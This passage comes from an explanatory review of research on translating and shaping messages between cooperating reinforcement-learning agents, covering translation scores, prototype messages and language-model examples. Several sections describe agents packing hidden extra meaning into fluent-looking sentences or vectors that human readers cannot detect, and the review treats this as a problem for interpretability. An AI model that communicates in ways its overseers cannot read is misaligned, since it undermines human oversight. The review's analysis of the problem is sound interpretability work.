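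1. Train a language model on a large amount of English.
2. Train it further on the agents' messages, so that both languages share one embedding space.
3. Damage sentences and messages by shuffling or removing symbols, and train the model to repair them.
4. Translate each message into English and back, and train the model to recover the original. Do the same for English sentences, starting in the other direction.

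Each message had six symbols from a set of 64, and the receiver chose among ten photographs. Levy and colleagues varied how much the nine wrong photographs resembled the target. They compared each translation with five human captions and kept the best BLEU score, which measures overlap in short word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Wrong photographs | Agents' accuracy | Code to English (BLEU) | English to code (BLEU) |
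|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 80% | 6.9 | 27.8 |
| Each from a different category | 78% | 9.2 | 26.8 |
| From the same broad group, such as a cow for a giraffe | 77% | 6.1 | 14.6 |
| From the same category, such as other giraffes | 71% | 7.4 | 39.3 |

Scores below 10 are low, but the same system scored only 5.7 when it translated Chinese captions, for which it had fewer examples. Translation into English worked best when the wrong photographs came from different categories, perhaps because the agents then had to convey the target's category.

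The code from the broad-group game translated worst in both directions and had the most varied messages. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, proved for two simplified models of language that translation errors fall as a language becomes more complex and as the two languages have more common ground. Varied messages aren't necessarily complex in their sense, but Levy and colleagues' result is a reason not to expect richer codes to be easier to translate.

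The English-to-code scores measure only how closely the translations resemble the agents' own messages, and they varied widely between training runs. The high score for the same-category game may partly reflect how repetitive that code was. One of its messages was just the symbol 53 repeated, and a translator can match much of such a code by repeating the right symbol.

### What each method needs

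| Method | Needs, besides the messages | Produces | Test of sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief matching (Andreas and colleagues) | Records of people playing the same game | A known phrase for each message, and the reverse | Recorded human messages, translated for agents: 60–73% (chance 50%) |
| NPMI dictionary (Lipinski and colleagues) | What the sender saw, as a list of features | Meanings of messages and their parts | Messages written by a program: 30–90% on average (chance 20%) |
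| CSAR (Boldt and Mortensen) | What each message described, as a list of features | Meanings of message parts | None |
| ASRD | Properties of each image | Patterns of fixed symbols | None |
| Unsupervised translation (Levy and colleagues) | Many English sentences about similar scenes | Sentences, and messages from sentences | Resemblance to agents' messages only |

If messages are vectors, researchers can also fit a map between them and word embeddings, or look up the nearest sentence.

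Every method in the table can find only meanings that somebody has supplied as features, phrases or captions. Levy and colleagues suspect that agents in the same-category game relied on camera angle, background and object size. Captions seldom mention camera angle, so a translator trained on them would probably name objects instead.

### Fluent sentences and what the messages carried

A fluent translation can be wrong even when the original is clear. Levy and colleagues' system translated a Chinese caption about two zebras on grassland as a herd of elephants crossing a lush green field. Someone who reads Chinese could notice that mistake by reading the original, but nobody could do the same with an agent's message. The system also ended its translation of one message with "and a mouse", although the photograph showed no mouse. Levy and colleagues think it was filling out the sentence to the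 usual length of a caption.

The messages also contain too little information to account for all the detail in the translations. In the same-category game their entropy, a measure of how varied they are, was 6.8 bits, equivalent to about 110 equally common messages. The translator rendered one message as "Two men are playing a video game together", which matches a human caption word for word. The message may have distinguished that photograph from many others, but the translator must have taken much of the sentence from its knowledge of captions.

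As a control, Levy and colleagues translated messages from untrained agents and got a BLEU score of 0.07. The trained agents' messages clearly gave the translator more usable information. But the control translations also resembled ordinary English much less, so part of the gap in scores may reflect fluency. A better control would pair the trained agents' translations with the wrong photographs, to measure how well a plausible caption scores when it describes a different image.

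Another program, CLIP, scored how well the text matched the photographs. The best group of translations averaged 0.19, compared with 0.15 for the control and 0.29 for human captions. By this measure, these translations closed less than a third of the gap between random messages and human captions.

Success in the game doesn't prove that the messages have readable content either. Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, proved that agents can play a referential game optimally with messages that group images arbitrarily. Suppose the agents randomly assign 100 images to ten messages, ten images to each, and the receiver memorises the list. When the receiver has to choose between two images, the wrong one has a different message about 90% of the time, and the receiver always chooses correctly. Otherwise it guesses, so it is right about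 95% of the time overall. No other way of dividing the images among ten messages does better, even though images that share a message may have nothing in common.

The proof assumes a receiver with unlimited capacity, and the codes that agents learned were less arbitrary. On handwritten digits, images with the same message varied 31% less than they would have if the agents had assigned messages at random. The reduction was 64% for agents that had to reconstruct the image instead of picking it out. Even so, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, found that successful agents represented photographs in closely matching ways, but that these representations did not capture what kinds of objects the photographs showed. A translator could still describe those objects if they tended to appear with whatever the agents had noticed.

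Levy and colleagues propose a more direct check but have not carried it out. They would translate a message into English and back into the code, then test whether the receiver still gets the information it needs. This would show whether the English preserved the useful content, although the translator could pass by encoding that content in odd word choices.

Choosing new test cases deliberately also helps. *Intercepting the Kangaroo* (2026) examines dictionary entries that fit every scene observed so far but name the wrong thing. In 50 artificial worlds whose vocabulary the experimenters knew, choosing what to test eliminated such errors. For a message translated as "giraffe", an investigator could show the sender a photograph of a giraffe indoors, then one of the usual trees and grass without a giraffe, and see which produces the message.

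## Agent messages placed among word embeddings

A dictionary covers only messages that somebody has already collected, so it doesn't help with new ones. Training agents to bring their messages closer to human language could remove this limit. If messages with similar meanings lie close together, and some of them correspond to words people know, a person can guess what an unfamiliar message means from its neighbours. An agent can do the same with an unfamiliar word. This approach requires changing how the agents are trained, so it cannot help with agents that are already trained.

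### Playing the game and naming pictures

Lazaridou and colleagues tried to make their agents' code more readable by also training the sender to name photographs. In each training round, the sender was equally likely to play the referential game or to choose one of 100 names for a photograph. It used the same layer of its network to represent pictures in both tasks, so what it learned from naming could carry over to the game, where it had 100 symbols, one for each name.

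The agents still learned to play perfectly. The sender now used 88 symbols, while the same type of sender without naming practice used 38. In 632 test pairs whose target had one of the 100 names, it sent the right name 47% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. A reader who took every word literally would still have been misled in about half of those rounds.

To find out whether people could understand the symbols, the researchers trained agents on a different set of pictures, cut from ordinary photographs. They kept the naming task, then showed people 298 pairs of these pictures with the name for the sender's symbol, and asked which picture was more related to that name. Ten people judged each pair, and 68% of the answers were correct, compared with 50% expected by chance. If people guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in 36% of cases.

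This was a hard test, because people had used at least one of the 100 words to describe the pictures in only 8% of the pairs, so the sender often had to use a related word. All ten people chose correctly when it sent "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and eight of ten did when it sent "fence" for a patch of land. People used their own knowledge to connect dolphins with the sea. The agents had no comparable way to deal with a new word, because their symbols were one-hot and "dolphin" was no closer to "whale" than to "fence".

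The naming task was probably essential. Bouchacourt and Baroni repeated the game without it and then tested the trained agents on pairs of random noise patterns, which contain no objects. The agents still succeeded 95% of the time. When the researchers swapped the target and the other pattern, the sender's preferred symbol changed in over 99% of the pairs. The symbols apparently expressed some comparison between the two images, so a reader would not have found the names of objects in them.

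### When agents drift away from English

Mixing a game with language lessons can also produce messages that look like English but work only between the agents. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, had speakers describe cartoon scenes in sentences, so that a listener could pick the right scene from two similar ones. They tested each speaker with the agent it had trained with and with people:

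| How the speaker learned | Correct with partner agent | Correct with people |
|---|---|---|
| Game only | 98% | 50% |
| Human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Both at once, captions given a tenth of the weight | 94% | 71% |
| Both at once, equal weights | 90% | 69% |
| Captions first, then choosing among 20 candidate captions | 83% | 86% |

A speaker that learned both at once did much better with its partner, but worse with people, than one that learned from captions alone. Some of its sentences were ungrammatical. Other speakers changed the meanings of words, for instance by using "tree" for the ground. The hardest problem to notice arose even when a speaker could only choose among captions that people had written. In one round it sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person could only guess between them, but the partner chose correctly, so the two agents must have attached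 extra meaning to the sentence.

The last method in the table avoids much of this drift by freezing the caption-writing network, so the game trains only the speaker's choice of caption. This was the only one of these speakers that did significantly better with people than the caption-only speaker.

Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, found that agents should learn from human examples before they start playing. The three-image game shows why. Suppose the agents have invented b for the dog, c for the truck and a for the apple, and an example then teaches them that a means the dog. They now have two symbols for the dog and none for the apple. If the example comes first, they can work out through play how to use b and c for the truck and the apple, without having to unlearn anything.

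When the target language was English, agents that saw examples only before they began to play did much worse than agents that kept alternating between examples and play. Each period of play usually made the alternating agents worse at English, but the next set of examples more than made up for it.

### Similar messages for similar things

None of this training makes similar messages mean similar things. Ben Zion and colleagues call a code spatially meaningful if two images with nearby messages are, on average, more alike than two images picked at random. They prove that a sender that adapts to its receiver will have such a code when the receiver must reconstruct the image, is reasonably accurate, and produces output that changes only gradually with the message. There is no such guarantee when the receiver must instead pick the image out from several candidates.

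In Ben Zion and colleagues' experiments, neither game produced much order. Images with similar messages varied less than chance would predict, but only by 3–4% for pictures of simple shapes and 7–9% for handwritten digits. The digit results slightly contradicted the theory, since picking out the image produced more order than reconstructing it. The researchers suspect that the groups of similar messages were too large for a sensitive test, but designers can't count on a well-ordered message space appearing by itself.

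### When one-hot messages are a poor choice

One-hot messages rule out such an order from the start. Tucker and colleagues therefore asked when they are worth using. In their model, a speaker sends a list of numbers between 0 and 1, the channel adds random noise of the same strength to each number, and the listener guesses which message the speaker sent. Under the conditions mentioned earlier (equally serious mistakes, equally common messages and one dimension per message), their derivation says that the best messages **t**₁, **t**₂ and so on are the ones that maximise

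$$\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\lVert \mathbf{t}_i-\mathbf{t}_j\rVert^2,$$

the total squared distance between them.

The proof shows that one-hot messages are a local maximum, so no small shift increases this total. A large change sometimes does, even under the assumptions that favour one-hot messages. For example, among the four messages (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), two pairs are as far apart as one-hot messages would be, and the other four pairs are farther apart.

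They do worse when the assumptions fail. Tucker and colleagues simulated a case with three messages in which confusing the first two did not lower the reward. Putting both of these at (1, 1, 0) and the third at (0, 0, 1) raised the average reward from 0.91 to 0.96, because it increased the third message's distance from the other two from √2 to √3. In another case, the first two messages made up 99.8% of those sent. Moving them to opposite corners, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), with the rare message halfway between, raised the reward from 0.92 to 0.96.

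### How the prototype layer works

To let agents use positions like these, Tucker and colleagues gave the speaker a fixed number of prototype messages, stored as the rows of a matrix *T*. The speaker produces a message in four steps:

1. Its network gives each prototype a probability.
2. It takes the logarithm of each probability and adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution. This distribution has the convenient property that each prototype then comes out highest exactly as often as its probability says.
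3. It puts a 1 in the position of the highest total and 0s elsewhere, which gives a one-hot vector **d**.
4. It multiplies **d** by *T*, which picks out one row.

With prototypes for a cat, a dog and a truck, choosing the dog looks like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.05&0.30\\0.75&0.25&0.30\\0.25&0.90&0.55\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25&0.30\end{pmatrix}.$$

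Training can adjust the rows of *T* along with the rest of the network, and each round changes only the row that the speaker used.

Choosing the highest total causes a problem for training. If the totals are 1 for the cat, 2 for the dog and 0 for the truck, raising the cat's total to 1.01 changes nothing, so the algorithm cannot tell whether a higher score for the cat would help. The solution, which *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) calls the straight-through Gumbel estimator, is to send the real choice but calculate the adjustment from a smoother version of it. If *yᵢ* is the total for prototype *i*, the smooth version gives it the weight

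$$w_i=\frac{\exp(y_i/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(y_k/\tau)}.$$

With τ = 1, the weights are about 0.24 for the cat, 0.67 for the dog and 0.09 for the truck. Raising the cat's total now increases its weight a little, and the algorithm can estimate how that would change the reward.

The number τ is called the temperature, and lowering it makes the estimates less biased but more erratic, as *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) explains. At 0.1, the dog's weight is above 0.9999, which nearly matches the real choice but leaves very little slope to learn from in most rounds. Tucker and colleagues used 0.1 in simple navigation tasks and 1 in the photograph game they later tested with people.

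### Prototypes learned from the task alone

In the navigation tasks, a speaker knew which landmark was the target and a listener had to go there. The score is based on the listener's distance from the target, so values closer to 0 are better. These are the medians of five training runs:

| Task | Prototypes | One-hot |
|---|---|---|
| Three landmarks, nine numbers per message, noisy channel | −124 | −201 |
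| The same, but one landmark is the target only 2% of the time | −100 | −136 |
| Nine landmarks, three numbers per message, no noise | −60 | −96 |
| Nine landmarks, nine numbers per message, no noise | −65 | −66 |
| The same, noisy channel | −100 | −132 |

Prototypes helped in every case except the one with no noise and as many dimensions as landmarks. The nine landmarks stood in three groups, and the agents learned to give neighbouring landmarks similar messages. Noise then tended to send the listener to a landmark near the target instead of one on the other side of the map.

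Some agents could also interpret messages they had never received before. In another task with five prototypes, the researchers replaced a message with a point partway between two prototypes, and the listener often went to a place partway between those prototypes' destinations. The argument for ordered messages predicts this, although the meanings here were places on a plane, which are much easier to order than word meanings. In this task, where targets could appear anywhere, agents did worse with prototypes (−114) than with continuous messages (−98) or one-hot messages (−112).

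### Fixing the prototypes to words

A person cannot yet send a word to these agents, because nothing connects the positions of their messages to English. Tucker and colleagues connected them by setting each row of *T* to the embedding of a word and keeping it fixed during training. The words named ten classes of small photographs, six of animals and four of vehicles. A language model turned each name into 768 numbers, which principal component analysis reduced to three.

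Even with the positions fixed, the agents can use "cat" to mean a truck, because the game rewards any naming they share. To prevent this, the researchers gave the speaker 100 photographs paired with the right messages and penalised the squared difference between its message and the right one. The speaker trained on these examples before the game and kept returning to them during it, as Lowe and colleagues recommend. Using 1,000 examples instead of 100 made little difference.

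A new phrase can now reach the listener through the same language model. The vectors in the matrix above come from a set that Tucker and colleagues made by hand for comparison, with animals in one region and vehicles in another. Suppose a person types "puppy", which the agents have never encountered, and it lands at (0.70, 0.22, 0.33). Its distances from the three prototypes are

- dog: √(0.05² + 0.03² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.07
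- cat: √(0.05² + 0.17² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.18
- truck: √(0.45² + 0.68² + 0.22²) ≈ 0.84

The listener passes the three numbers through its network rather than looking up the nearest prototype, and the network will probably respond to "puppy" much as it responds to "dog". Noise during training makes this more likely, because the message for a dog then arrives at a slightly different point each time and the listener has to learn to respond to all the points nearby.

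A listener can infer less from a word's neighbours when the word names an unfamiliar kind of object. The hand-made vector for "deer", for example, lies 0.1 from "cat" and 1.0 from "ship". If the agents have never seen a deer, the listener might infer that the target is an animal, which is enough to choose between a deer and a ship but not between a deer and a horse.

Word embeddings can also place words with opposite meanings close together, because they reflect how people use words. People use "left" and "right" in very similar sentences, for example, but a robot that treated them as near-synonyms could do a lot of damage.

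### Agents listening to crowd workers

To test whether people could send messages to an agent, Tucker and colleagues asked 51 crowd workers to describe photographs in words, phrases or sentences that would distinguish them from other images. They used synonyms such as "puppy" and "canine" and details such as "furry" and "white". A program embedded each description and passed the embedding to a trained listener, which chose between two photographs.

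The researchers trained 120 teams, withholding one class of animal and one class of vehicle from each. Each cell in the table gives the figure for familiar classes first, then the figure for the two held-out classes. Chance is 50%.

| Type of message | Class name | Worker's description | Trained speaker's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes fixed to word embeddings | 93% / 58% | 70% / 56% | 93% / 66% |
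| Continuous, trained towards word embeddings | 91% / 55% | 73% / 53% | 91% / 68% |
| Prototypes placed by hand | 75% / 62% | – | 80% / 58% |
| One-hot | 96% / 50% | – | 96% / 69% |

The 70% result for workers' descriptions of familiar classes is good evidence that people can send such agents new phrases. It probably underestimates what the agents could do, because the program picked any description of the right class rather than a description of the specific photograph. A listener looking at a black dog might have received "white". Some workers had also misidentified the blurry photographs, including one who mistook a horse for an ostrich.

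The 56% accuracy for held-out classes is less impressive. With a standard error of 0.6 points, it is clearly better than chance, but a listener that knew the answer in 12% of trials and guessed in the rest would do as well. The test was also easy, because the choice was always between an animal and a vehicle. When the researchers replaced the names of the held-out classes with "animal" or "vehicle", accuracy was 60%, slightly higher than the 58% for the original names. The listeners evidently got little from an unfamiliar name beyond its broad category, and they often failed to identify the category.

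The researchers had encouraged agents to learn these categories by giving 0.75 points for confusing two animals or two vehicles, but nothing for mistaking an animal for a vehicle. With equal penalties for all mistakes and no noise in training, accuracy on held-out classes fell to 53% for both names and descriptions. But accuracy on descriptions of familiar classes rose to 74%, so the order that helps with new classes can make familiar ones harder to tell apart. The hand-placed prototypes showed a larger version of this trade-off, with the best result for names of held-out classes and the worst for familiar ones.

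The continuous messages did about as well as the prototypes when both used the same word embeddings. The advantage over one-hot messages therefore seems to come from sharing a space with words, with a fixed set of messages adding little. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses for comparison a later method in which agents send continuous messages and training pulls those messages towards embeddings of sentences about what the agents see.

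### People reading an unlabelled message

For the reading test, Tucker and colleagues trained new agents on all ten classes with messages of only two numbers, so that a person could see each message as a dot on a plane. They taught the speaker to use a separate prototype for each class but let training on the game determine where the prototypes were. People saw a map with eight dots labelled in English and one unlabelled red dot. They also saw a photograph of an animal and one of a vehicle, from the two classes without labels on the map, and chose the photograph that the red dot most likely referred to.

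People chose correctly 70% of the time on average. A second group used a map of the language model's embeddings of the class names and scored 66%. The comparison included 2,093 answers from 253 people, and the difference was not statistically significant at the usual .05 threshold (*p* = .073).

Even this figure overstates the evidence for a difference. The calculation treats every answer as independent, but the answers about agents came from only five training runs, with results of 49%, 70%, 74%, 76% and 79%. The standard error across these runs was 5 points, more than the gap between the two maps. In the worst run, the agents had not learned the game properly and failed to separate animals from vehicles. Without that run, people averaged about 75% and the difference became highly significant, but the researchers excluded it after seeing the result. Anyone using such agents would need to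 check that training had worked, and in this case the agents' own scores would have shown that it had not.

The experiment does support the idea that people can often read a message they have never seen before from its position. Unlike the person using Li and colleagues' map, these readers had no label to copy. But to choose correctly, they only had to notice whether the message lay among the animals or the vehicles, and the game had rewarded the agents for keeping those two groups apart. A choice between a dog and a horse would have shown whether readers can also interpret smaller distances.

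People did at least as well with positions learned from the game as with positions taken from language. The game's rewards matched the distinction that people had to make, whereas a two-dimensional plot of word embeddings has to compress many kinds of similarity. Word embeddings may still be the better choice when people need to send messages, because a new phrase has a position only in a space that the language model can map it into. The agents whose messages people read here had no such connection to English beyond the eight labels, and different agents received the workers' descriptions. The two experiments together therefore don't establish two-way understanding, which researchers later tried to achieve with prototype messages in live teams.

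## Agents trained to match a language model's messages

Training agents to send messages that resemble human language requires examples of what people would say, and reinforcement learning uses far more examples than people can easily provide. Tucker and colleagues could use just 100 labelled photographs because each label was one of ten class names. In a team task, a useful message depends on where an agent is, what it sees and what it is about to do, so somebody has to play the game to produce the examples. In *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024) had language models play it. Their method, LangGround, records the messages the language models send one another during play, then trains other agents to send similar messages in the same situations.

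### Language models as a source of examples

The researchers used two tasks. In predator-prey, three predators search a 5 × 5 grid for one stationary prey, and the task ends when all three have reached it. Predators can see nearby squares in the easier version, but only the square they are on in the harder one. In search and rescue, three agents look for five bombs in five rooms. A bomb can require up to three wire cutters, used in the right colour order, and each agent carries only two of the three colours.

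A program filled in templates to describe each agent's surroundings in English. GPT-4 then generated an action and a message to the agent's teammates, and the program identified the action by keyword. The prompt included the rules but no advice on how to cooperate or what to say. In the search and rescue task, the messages included both reports of what the sender was doing and requests, such as for a teammate to move to a particular room.

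The researchers stored each message with the sender's observation and action. They collected 1,893 examples for the harder version of predator-prey, 2,493 for the easier one and 2,550 for search and rescue. An OpenAI embedding model then converted each message into a vector of 256 numbers, the same length as the learning agents' messages.

Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that having language models play at every step takes a lot of computation and best suits tasks with a text interface. They instead have a language model write a program in advance that computes the messages each agent should receive. The language model works from a description of the goal and of every number in an agent's observation. A neural network tries to rebuild the full state of the game from the messages, and the language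 model revises the program twice, first to add information the agents are missing and then to even out the information different agents have. Someone who read the program could find out what the numbers in a message mean, although Bae and colleagues designed the method to improve the agents' play, not for human readers.

### Adding language to the loss

LangGround's learning agents start without any language. Each has a neural network that produces an action and a message **c**, and a gate that decides whether to send the message. At every step, the training algorithm checks whether the collection contains an example with the same observation and action. If it does, the embedding of that example, **r**, becomes the reference for the agent's message. The total loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

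$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\sum_{t}\sum_{i}\left[1-\cos(\mathbf{c}_t^i,\mathbf{r}_t^i)\right],$$

where *L*<sub>RL</sub> is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss and the sums run over time steps *t* and agents *i*. The penalty is 0 if the message points in the same direction as the reference, 1 if the two are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. When no example matches, the reference is a list of zeros, which gives the message no direction to move in.

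The weight λ sets the balance between the task and the language. The researchers used 1 in predator-prey and 10 in search and rescue. When they set it too high, the agents could not learn the task properly, and when they set it too low, the messages did not resemble English. *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also aligns messages with a language model's data, but uses compressed, discrete symbols.

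### From a vector to a sentence and back

A message of 256 numbers is still unreadable, even if it lies close to an English sentence. LangGround translates it by finding the stored sentence whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with it. Suppose that messages have only three numbers and an agent sends (6, 3, 2), which has length 7. The three embeddings below are invented, and each has length 3:

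| Stored sentence | Embedding | Cosine with the message |
|---|---|---|
| "Converging on prey location at (1,3)" | (2, 2, 1) | (12 + 6 + 2)/21 ≈ 0.95 |
| "Converging on prey location at (3,3)" | (2, 1, 2) | (12 + 3 + 4)/21 ≈ 0.90 |
| "Moving down from (0,3)" | (1, −2, 2) | (6 − 6 + 4)/21 ≈ 0.19 |

The reader gets the first sentence. If the last number in the message had been 4 instead of 2, the second sentence would have scored higher, 0.98 to 0.94, and the reader would have gone to a different square.

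As with Tucker and colleagues' agents, a person can type any sentence, including one outside the collection, and the agents receive its embedding, here 256 numbers, as they would a teammate's message. The sentences a person receives from the agents, however, always come from the collection.

The loss controls the direction of the agents' messages but not their length. This may be a problem because LangGround agents act on the average of the messages they receive. If a teammate's message had length 7 and a person's sentence had length 1, the average would mostly reflect the teammate's message unless somebody rescaled the two first.

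### Situations without examples

In all three versions of the tasks, the average cosine similarity between the agents' messages and the references was about 0.8. The researchers also trained agents in the harder predator-prey task without placing the prey on four of the 25 squares. When the prey later appeared on those squares, the agents still completed the task, and the similarity was between 0.78 and 0.82.

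Those four squares were an easy test of generalisation, because the prey had appeared on every square around each of them during training. Results were much worse when the researchers used a 10 × 10 grid and supplied examples for only some of the situations. They measured similarity in the situations without examples:

| Situations with examples | Cosine similarity | Equivalent angle |
|---|---|---|
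| 100% | 0.775 | 39° |
| 75% | 0.667 | 48° |
| 50% | 0.304 | 72° |
| 25% | 0.188 | 79° |

With 100% coverage, every situation should have examples, so the first row is best read as an upper limit. Agents evidently coped with some gaps, but their messages had lost most of their resemblance to English by the time half of the examples were missing. The teams also performed worse with fewer examples. A designer who wants readable messages about rare events therefore can't rely on examples of common ones, and rare events may be when a person most needs to understand the agents.

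### What the nearest sentence can hide

The lookup always returns a fluent sentence, even if nothing in the collection fits. A message 79° from the correct sentence would look just as convincing to the reader as one 39° away. Showing the similarity score would help only with messages that are far from every sentence. When the prey was on the unfamiliar square (1,1), the average similarity was 0.81, and the example translation put the prey at (1,0). The average was also 0.81 for (1,3), where the example translation gave the right square.

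High similarity can be misleading because sentences about the same game tend to resemble one another. In the three-number example, the message (4, 3, 3) lies halfway between the sentences for prey at (1,3) and (3,3) and has a cosine of 0.97 with both. An agent that sent this message for either location would incur a penalty of only 0.03 without showing which of the two squares the prey was on. A more useful measure would be how often the lookup returns a sentence with the right location.

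Embedding models may be particularly poor at distinguishing such details. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each paired with two answers that differed only in a number, such as 20% and 5%. The correct answer's embedding was closer to the question's 54% of the time, barely better than chance. This is indirect evidence about LangGround, which used a larger relative of one of the models tested. LangGround's lookup is also an easier task, because it requires telling two locations apart but not judging which number is greater.

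Messages may also contain information that no stored sentence expresses. If a message of length 1 has a cosine of 0.8 with its reference, the part of it at right angles to the reference has length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. Some of that part is probably error, but the other agents receive the whole vector, and reinforcement learning rewards any use of it that helps the team. The speakers that Lazaridou and colleagues trained on captions put extra meaning into ordinary sentences, and LangGround agents have much more room to do so. The round-trip test that Levy and colleagues proposed would also help detect this extra information. If the team did worse when each message was replaced with the embedding of its translation, the translations must have left out something the agents were using.

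A more radical solution is to design messages that can be taken apart. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives every teammate, attribute and value its own long vector. To encode a teammate's health, an agent combines the vectors for that teammate, for health and for the value with a reversible operation. It then adds up the results for everything it sees. A reader reverses the operation for one teammate and one attribute, and picks the value whose vector is most similar to what remains. This is still a nearest-match search, but an error in decoding a teammate's health doesn't affect the decoded position.

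The drawback is that people decide in advance what messages contain, so the agents learn to use a code but don't invent one. Song and colleagues tested the method without human participants, in teams where a language model replaced one of the trained agents in a StarCraft battle. On one map, the score fell from 79.0 for a fully trained team to 68.4 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 31.6 with GLM-4-7. The language models could read their teammates' messages in English, but a program wrote theirs by encoding what they saw and did.

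### Mixed teams

The LangGround researchers tested communication in both directions by putting one language model in a team with two trained agents. The trained agents' messages reached it as stored sentences, and its own sentences reached them as embeddings. The table shows the average number of steps needed to finish, so lower is better:

| Team | Predator-prey, easier | Predator-prey, harder | Search and rescue |
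|---|---|---|---|
| LangGround agents only | 4.3 | 10.9 | 22.0 |
| Language models only | 6.8 | 11.6 | 15.9 |
| LangGround agents and a language model | 8.5 | 15.5 | 23.2 |
| Autoencoder agents and a language model | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| Agents without messages and a language model | 10.6 | 20.0 | 32.4 |

The autoencoder agents use the method of Lin and colleagues, so their messages have no connection to English. They are the fairest comparison because agents that can exchange messages may beat agents that can't, even if the language model can't interpret the messages. LangGround agents did better than the autoencoder agents in both versions of predator-prey and worse in search and rescue.

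All three differences are small compared with the variation between episodes. With 24 episodes for each team and task, the differences would be only about 1, 1.5 and 1 standard errors even if all the episodes were independent. The experiment is therefore weak evidence both that aligned messages helped in predator-prey and that they hurt in search and rescue.

Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues suggest that in the harder search-and-rescue task, the reward shaped messages more towards usefulness and less towards English. But the average similarity to the references in that task was 0.79, almost the same as in predator-prey. Another possibility is that translation errors matter more when a message names a room, a bomb and a colour. A predator sent to the square next to the prey is still close to it, but an agent that uses the wrong cutter wastes its turn.

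The researchers used a language model in place of a person because they had limited time and resources. The same version of GPT-4 had written the examples that shaped the agents' messages, so its sentences probably resembled those examples, making it easier for the agents to work with. People would phrase things differently, and the experiment did not test how well the agents would cope with that.

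### Agents that learn to write and read descriptions

Agents that send words don't need a lookup. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau and colleagues teach agents a tiny language while the agents learn the task. In one predator-prey task, the language has six words: "Prey", "North", "South", "East", "West" and "Center". A hand-written program supplies the examples by converting observations into descriptions such as "Prey North", so this method doesn't need a language model.

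Each agent has separate training objectives for writing and reading:

1. To learn to write, it predicts the description of what it sees, one word at a time. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right word. If it gave "North" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69, and at 0.9 it is 0.11.
2. To learn to read, it turns descriptions and observations into vectors. Training raises the cosine similarity of pairs that belong together and lowers it for pairs that don't.

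The total loss adds these to the two usual reinforcement learning losses, one for choosing actions and one for estimating future reward. The algorithm divides each of the four losses by its value in the previous round of training so that none dominates.

Across five tasks, with seven training runs each, these agents had better final results than agents that invented their own messages, including a version of LangGround. Their messages averaged only 1.19 words. Part of the benefit came from learning the language rather than communicating with it, since agents that learned to describe their surroundings but never exchanged messages outperformed agents that did neither.

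Toquebiau and colleagues also measured how well the vectors from which their agents wrote messages formed separate groups for different descriptions. On a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, their agents scored 0.59 and the LangGround version scored 0.06. That version used only four numbers per message, while the original used 256, so the result may be weak evidence about LangGround at full size.

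The same caution applies to a test in which agents from different training runs had to work together. The new agents lost some of their success but remained the best in every combination. The small LangGround agents lost about as much as agents whose messages had no connection to language, even though a shared set of English examples ought to help separately trained agents interpret each other's messages.

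To test whether people could send messages to the agents, the researchers put trained agents in an empty grid and inserted reports of prey in each direction. The agents generally became more likely to move the right way. The effect was less clear for "west", because these agents already tended to go left. No participants took part, and the inserted messages used only words the agents had practised. Anyone who knows English should find the agents' messages easy to read, but the agents can't mention anything the six words don't cover, such as how far away the prey is.

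### Understanding free text

People rarely keep to six words, and running a large language model to interpret every sentence may take too long if, say, a child has just stepped into the road. In *Semantic Encoders Enable Robust Communication-Aware Reinforcement Learning Policies*, a paper in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, Srikanth, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use a language model only before the agent starts learning:

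1. A language model writes many different phrasings of the messages that might be useful in the task.
2. Sentence-BERT, a much smaller model, turns each phrasing into an embedding.
3. A variational autoencoder compresses the embeddings into a few numbers. Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, it adds some randomness to the compressed version, which encourages it to place similar sentences close together.
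4. The agent learns the task by reinforcement, with the compressed message as an extra part of its observation.

The researchers tested this in two simulations. In one, the agent lands a spacecraft and must avoid danger zones it can't see. In the other, it drives on a motorway where other vehicles may merge into its path. A hand-written program that knows about the hidden dangers sends warnings in English. Each warning becomes two numbers in the landing task and 32 in the driving task.

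Messages raised the average score from −7.40 to −3.36 in the landing task and from 13.98 to 18.17 in the driving task, even when the wording was new to the agent. Both improvements were statistically significant but modest compared with the variation between episodes. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen landing with messages would beat one without them about 63% of the time, compared with about 59% for driving.

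The comparison shows that the agent benefited from the warnings, but not how much of their content it understood. Measuring that would require comparing new phrasings with familiar ones, or with a perfect code for the same warnings. The agent receives messages but never sends them, so the study tests only one direction of communication. No people took part, and the program that sent the warnings was always right. Srikanth and colleagues plan to train agents to filter out mistaken or deceptive messages. This would matter with human partners, because an agent that has received only correct warnings has had no reason to learn to ignore wrong ones.

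## Agents that communicate by drawing

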